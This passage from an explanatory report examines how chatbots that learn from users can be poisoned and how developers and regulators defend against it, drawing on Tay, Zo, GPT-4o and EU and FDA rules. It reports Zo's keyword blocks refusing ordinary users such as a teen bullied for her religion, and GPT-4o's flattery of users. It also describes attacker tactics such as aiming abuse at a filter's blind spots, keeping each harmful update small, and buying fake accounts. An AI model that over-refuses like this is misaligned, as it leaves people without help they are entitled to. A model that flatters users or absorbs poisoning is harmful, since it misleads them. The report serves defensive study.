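The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic replies to toxic prompts. The subtle abuse includes agreeing with a toxic remark or ignoring signs that a user may harm themselves.

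| Training | Offensive language, 30% of examples | Subtle abuse, 10% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic examples, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Filter alone | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Polite replacements | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Polite replacements and DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Optimus also did well against the reworded abuse that Weeks and colleagues had used to poison a small chatbot through its conversations. It cut the rate of toxic replies to toxic prompts from 55% to 0.6%, while Weeks and colleagues' own filters cut it to 18%. But Cheruvu and colleagues measured most of their results with programs that caught only about 60% of toxic text, so the true rates were probably higher.

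The defence needs a filter that catches a reasonable share of each common kind of abuse. Cheruvu and colleagues claim that the defence works even if the filter misses 85% of one kind, but this was roughly true only for the two less common kinds of subtle abuse. When the filter missed 85% of the most common kind, the model gave toxic replies to 46% of the test prompts for all three kinds together. When it missed 55%, the figure was still 28%. An attacker could therefore concentrate on one kind of abuse that the filter often misses.

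Optimus also relies on a trustworthy starting model and trustworthy training software. In one test, it roughly doubled training time, from 1.2 to 2.5 hours, excluding the time needed to write the replacements. It detects only toxicity, so it would presumably miss a politely worded falsehood, such as the invented financial news that other researchers taught a model through votes.

### Choosing settings with a guarantee

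Filters and repairs work against the attacks somebody has tried. The mathematical bounds of Bose and colleagues cover every strategy open to an attacker who watches the learner and adapts, and a developer can also use them to design the learner. The developer chooses the settings that minimise

loss without an attack + κ × largest possible loss under attack

where κ expresses how much robustness matters compared with ordinary performance.

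The weight a running average gives each new input affects how much harm hostile users can do. Suppose honest inputs are 0, a random 1% of inputs are hostile and can be at most 1, and the harm is the square of the average. The greatest long-run harm is then about 0.00035 if each new input has a weight of 0.05, but 0.0034 if the weight is 0.5. The harm is nearly ten times as great for the faster-learning average because a single hostile input can shift it much further, and squaring makes large errors count for more.

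Bose and colleagues applied the method to simple image classifiers when 1% to 5% of inputs were hostile. They chose the step size and the strength of a penalty on large parameters using some pairs of classes, such as the digits 4 and 9, and then tested the settings on another pair. Three kinds of attack did less damage than the calculated maximum. They also tried the method on a small model that scored chatbot answers for helpfulness, which is closer to learning from users' votes. Only a linear scorer learned, while the language model that supplied its input stayed fixed.

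The guarantee would still fail if a crowd of users arrived suddenly. Like the guarantees for bandit algorithms that tolerate corrupted feedback, it may also offer little assurance about a single person or product that an attacker targets.

### Caps and the price of fake accounts

A cap on each user's influence prevents a few busy accounts from dominating what a system learns. If 95 honest people each send one message and five hostile people each send 100, the hostile users send 84% of the messages. Counting every user equally reduces their share of the influence to 5%. To get back to 84%, they would need 500 accounts instead of five.

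The cap only helps if those extra accounts are hard to get. A developer can require a login, a phone number or a payment, or make new accounts wait before their feedback counts. If honest users supply H contributions, each account can supply at most c, and an account costs k, an attacker who wants a hostile share of s has to pay about

k × sH / [c(1 − s)]

For example, with 10,000 honest contributions and a cap of ten per account, an attacker needs 112 accounts to supply 10% of the total. At invented prices of $1 and $20 per account, they would cost $112 and $2,240. The two safeguards work best together because, under the formula, halving the cap doubles the attacker's bill and so does doubling the price of an account, so doing both quadruples it.

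The calculation has to count only the honest contributions on the subject under attack. If 90 of the 10,000 concern that subject, ten hostile ones make up 10% of the contributions on it, and a single $20 account can supply them. A lower cap for each subject would help, as would a rule that the system learns nothing about a subject until enough different people have contributed on it.

Charging for accounts or requiring a phone number doesn't stop an attacker who has money or supporters. When eBay gave more weight to registered users, the researchers attacking its recommendations registered ten accounts. Attackers can also buy old accounts with a good record, or build one themselves before turning hostile. Real people acting together don't need fake accounts, and a company may not be able to distinguish them from sincere fans using the data alone. These requirements also affect honest users,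 some of whom can't pay or have good reasons not to give a company their phone number.

### Delays, tests and old versions

Updating a system less often dilutes a burst of hostile input. Suppose a bot gets 1,000 honest messages a day, and users of a forum send it 1,000 hostile ones on a single afternoon. The hostile messages make up half of that day's input if the bot updates daily, but only about 3% of the month's input if it updates monthly. The developer also gets time to investigate, and attackers have to wait weeks to see what worked. But if the attackers keep sending 1,000 messages a day, they will still supply half of the input to a monthly update.

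A developer can require people to approve what a system learns before it takes effect. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) quotes Lauren Kunze, the head of the chatbot company Pandorabots, which used this safeguard. Its bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they would retain for everyone. Kunze said that organised groups from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and failed. She gave no figures and was promoting her own product, but the claim is plausible because an attacker has to get each lesson past a person. Reviewers might still miss a subtle falsehood, and a busy product would need many of them or have to learn from a small sample.

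Every update also needs a test before release. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced the chatbot, describes a plan to publish comparisons of each new version with earlier ones. If a developer compares a new version only with the one before it, a patient attacker can keep each change small. A rule that lets a score fall by one point per update allows a fall of 20 points over 20 updates. Also comparing every version with the launch version would reveal the decline. It wouldn't reveal damage that the test questions don't cover, such as abusive replies triggered by a word the attacker chose, so the questions need to change and include the subjects that attackers are likely to target.

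When a test misses something, the developer can restore an older version, as OpenAI did after the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The saved version has to predate the attack. If a company updates its system weekly and keeps only the last four versions, an attack that goes unnoticed for six weeks will have affected all of them. The company can easily avoid this by keeping a few much older versions. It must also remove the hostile input from its training data, or the next update will teach the system the same thing again. Restoring an older version also erases everything the system has learned from honest users since that version was saved.

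### What honest users lose

Most of these safeguards slow learning from all users. A bot that updates monthly may be weeks behind on news and slang, and one that waits for many people to agree will be slow to learn about anything unusual.

A filter based on disagreement with the model drops some groups of honest users more than others, because it can't easily distinguish trolls from people whose language the model interprets badly. Suppose the model's predictions differ from 30% of the labels given by an honest minority, perhaps because its members use a word among themselves that outsiders consider an insult. The rule that drops users when at least three of their ten labels differ from the predictions would drop 62% of this minority, compared with about 1% of other honest users. The next model would then learn even less about how they speak, and its predictions might differ from more of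 their labels. A developer could check how many users the filter drops from each group and have people review the disputed cases.

Microsoft used a much blunter safeguard for Zo, the chatbot it launched nine months after Tay, by blocking certain topics. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* found that Zo declined to discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. A Quartz writer who tested Zo for over a year found that single words could trigger the block regardless of context. Zo was sympathetic when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, but told her it didn't want to discuss religion when she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted happily about going to church. The writer objected that a bot posing as a teenage friend was turning away the young people who most needed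 a kind answer.

Blocking topics is a reasonable safeguard because users can't change a fixed rule by talking to the bot, however long they try, and a tester can check the rule in minutes. Tay did its worst damage on a fairly small set of subjects, so Microsoft had good reason to keep its next bot away from them. Quartz concedes that even people can struggle to tell casual uses of the word "Jew" from anti-Semitic ones, and software in 2016 was far worse at it. Microsoft said it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation" and was still refining the limits. Some of the blocks became less strict soon after Quartz contacted the company.

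Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid religion, but this block failed at least once. In 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft said it had taken action to eliminate this kind of behaviour.

A topic block also restricts only what a bot says. If the bot keeps learning from conversations on blocked topics, users can still change it, and the effects may appear when the developer loosens the rule or a user finds a way around it. Microsoft would have served Zo's users better by writing a kind reply for a teenager bullied over her religion, for example, and keeping that conversation out of the data Zo learned from.

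## What is now required of systems that keep learning?

The main European and American rules do not require developers to simulate a crowd of hostile users before releasing a system that learns from the public. EU law will require makers of high-risk AI systems to guard against data poisoning, and it already requires very large platforms to assess the risk of manipulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. NIST and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, each publish a catalogue of attacks that developers can use voluntarily.

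| Rule or standard | Who has to follow it | What it covers | Simulated hostile users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Feedback loops and, where appropriate, data poisoning | Not mentioned |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yearly risk assessments, including deliberate manipulation | Not mentioned |
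| FDA change control plans | Makers of medical software who choose to use one | Planned changes and the tests for them | Not required |
| NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS | Nobody | Descriptions of known attacks | Not required |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Article 15 covers only systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An entertainment chatbot like Tay would probably fall outside it. The article also doesn't apply yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), systems on the law's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

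The European Commission's *Article 15* contains two duties relevant to systems that learn online. One requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased output will influence later input. This can happen without hostile users. For example, a hiring tool might slightly favour graduates of one university. Employers would then hire more of them, and if the tool retrained on who got hired, the new data would reinforce its preference.

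The other duty, on security, covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's output by exploiting its weaknesses, and calls for measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". It is unclear whether this includes feedback poisoning, since a person who votes against good answers is using a button the developer provided. A court might decide that users have permission to vote but not to sabotage the system. The duty on feedback loops would fit better if a high-risk system began to flatter people, as ChatGPT did in 2025, because sincere users can cause that problem by rewarding answers they like.

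*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 paper, connects feedback loops with the more familiar problem of data in use coming to differ from test data. This can happen when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. In a feedback loop, the system's own output causes the change, so normal operation can make a test set misleading even if it was adequate at launch.

Article 15 doesn't mention simulated attacks. Article 9 of the same law requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, but it doesn't specify an attack by hostile users. A regulator could still reasonably ask how a company knows its system resists poisoning if nobody has tried to poison it. Article 55 does require adversarial testing, but only of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Even then, a developer could apparently comply by attacking a fixed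 model, without letting it learn from the attackers.

### Risk assessments by large platforms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), better known as the Digital Services Act, puts special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess their services' risks to society at least once a year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 34(2), which Prighter reproduces, requires them to consider deliberate manipulation, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

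A platform could meet this duty with a written analysis. Simulating attackers would make the analysis more convincing, but Article 34 doesn't require it. The assessment before a platform introduces a new function is the closest thing in the article to a launch test. It would examine a recommender as it behaves at launch, but users may change that behaviour considerably before the next yearly assessment.

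The duty also falls on the platform, not on everyone who releases a bot there. If a small company launched something like Tay on X today, Article 34 would bind X, but the people who knew the bot's update rule would work for the small company.

*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its binding articles, give coordinated manipulation and fake accounts as examples of what platforms should consider. On 17 December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Act. The announcement, reproduced in *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, says the Commission would examine how TikTok had managed the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender. Opening proceedings does not establish that a company broke the law.

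Outsiders may find it hard to learn how carefully platforms examine such attacks. The European Board for Digital Services must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and the measures against them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report as largely a descriptive compilation. Such a report can list manipulation as a risk without estimating how many fake accounts an attack would need.

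### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new review from the FDA. This is awkward for software that improves by retraining, so a December 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without applying again.

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should describe each intended change, the method for making and testing it, and its benefits and risks. An August 2025 edition replaced that guidance, and the FDA's summary of the new edition lists the same three parts.

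Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in X-ray images and wants to retrain it every year on new images. In its plan, the company would specify where the images come from and which ones it sets aside for testing. It might also require each new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in the test images without raising more false alarms. The 2024 guidance recommends comparing a new version with both the previous version and the original device, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed over several updates. If the new version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave that change out.

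A plan can also cover software that updates itself without human review. The FDA recognises that these devices are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates. They should also state how often they expect updates and whether every device will change in the same way, because a hospital's copy that learns only from local patients could come to behave differently from the copy the FDA reviewed.

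The guidance is not binding, but a company that uses an approved plan has to follow that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers writing about the current edition, point out that some changes still require a new application. Under the 2024 guidance, a device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a device is illegal.

### Could a public chatbot have such a plan?

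Much of the idea would work for a chatbot or recommender. Its developer could specify which conversations it may learn from, how often it updates and which tests each version must pass. The developer could also decide beforehand who can stop a release. If a plan had required OpenAI to resolve its expert testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI could not have justified the release by users' favourable votes alone.

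The maker of the tumour software chooses its training images, whereas a public chatbot learns from anyone who uses it. According to an FDA briefing, change control plans should help devices cope with shifts in their data, such as those from new diseases or changes in clinical practice. Hostile users, unlike new diseases, can study a company's tests and look for something they leave out. Publishing summaries of testing methods and performance requirements, as the FDA recommends, could help them do this. The developer of a public chatbot could publish the kinds of test it uses but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

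Frequent updates also give attackers more chances to get past the test. Suppose an attacker can make every proposed update harmful and the test catches 95% of harmful updates. With one update a year, the attacker has a 5% chance of success that year. With four updates a day, there are 28 attempts in a week. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one harmful update passes is

1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%

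To reduce the weekly chance of missing a harmful update to 5%, the test would have to catch about 99.8% of them. Few attackers could make every update harmful, but a test that is good enough for a system updated yearly may be inadequate for one that learns all day.

The FDA also asks for a limited number of specific changes. Nobody could list everything a chatbot might usefully learn from conversation. Its developer could instead list what must stay the same, such as its refusal to insult people, and limit how far each version may differ from the launch version on those points. The list would miss some harms, but testers could check each item on it after every update.

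Medical software is starting to raise the same difficulty. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. The FDA's paper explores an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, in which the developer would first test the device's knowledge and safety, then confirm that it works in real or realistic conditions. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

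Doctors keep most of what they knew when they passed their exams, and a few dishonest patients are unlikely to change how doctors treat everyone else. A system that learns online lacks this stability, so its developer would need to repeat the competence test after updates or have good reason to think the updates could do only limited damage.

### How the voluntary catalogues describe Tay

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning and describes defences. The guidance is voluntary and mainly helps developers decide what to look for. It distinguishes poisoning that makes a system worse for everyone from poisoning aimed at a few cases. NIST considers the first kind usually detectable from standard performance measures, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. NIST also warns that most defences are supported by experiments, not proofs, so new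 attacks may defeat them.

In its taxonomy, NIST lists Tay first among its examples of real-world poisoning attacks and asserts that the bot "was updated in real-time based on user interactions". In another example, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the third, somebody submitted many similar samples of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and caused it to misclassify them. NIST writes that the attackers in all three cases relied on the system continuing to update after release.

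According to MITRE ATLAS's more detailed account of Tay, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, users exploited the "repeat after me" function to skew Tay's dataset towards abuse. Tay then learned the abuse and repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users. Russell Thomas proposed a similar theory in 2016 but then withdrew it for lack of examples.

In their catalogues, MITRE and NIST are therefore both more certain than the public evidence justifies. That evidence shows that Tay echoed users, but not whether it learned from them. MITRE or NIST may have had information that Microsoft never published, but the steps in the ATLAS record include no log or pair of conversations showing that a user's words entered the dataset and reached somebody else. The case also doesn't quite fit the definition in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, under which attackers introduce bad data through a supplier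 or after gaining access to the system. Tay's users didn't have to break in, because Microsoft had invited them to talk to it.

A July memorandum from INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, still lists Tay first among its real-world cases of data poisoning. A developer who relies on such lists might filter everything a bot learns and still leave in a function that lets strangers dictate its posts. The lists can also make the record of real attacks look stronger than it is. Tay, a doubtful case, is one of only three examples of poisoning that NIST gives in this part of its taxonomy.

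### Microsoft after Tay

TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* reports that Microsoft presented such failures as a reason for research on an improved Tay and on AI more broadly. Zo, which followed in December 2016, avoided several of the subjects on which Tay had caused the most offence, so Tay very likely influenced it.

Tay's link to later changes is less certain. Microsoft issued guidelines for developers of conversational bots in 2018, and its AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published lessons from its work in 2025. Tay may have influenced both, but the order of events can't establish that, since chatbots had become much more common by 2018 and language models had brought new risks by 2025. A planning document that gave Tay as a reason would be better evidence than a later account that starts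 with Tay because it suits the story.

### What developers disclose

Large AI developers now publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they intend to test for, and system cards, which report tests of a particular model. A system card usually describes a model at its release, so even a thorough one can leave out how hostile feedback might change later versions.

OpenAI and Cursor have published some of the most detailed accounts of training on users' reactions. OpenAI has explained which checks it made before the flattering GPT-4o update, and Cursor has described testing frequent new versions of its coding models. Neither account describes an experiment in which hostile users tried to steer a model over several updates, though the companies may run such tests privately.

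A developer could disclose the result of such a test without revealing its filters or the attackers' prompts. It might report the number of updates, the hostile share of the votes, and how often new users got harmful answers with and without the attackers. Readers would also need to know how many times the developer repeated the test and whether the attackers could see the effect of each update before voting again.
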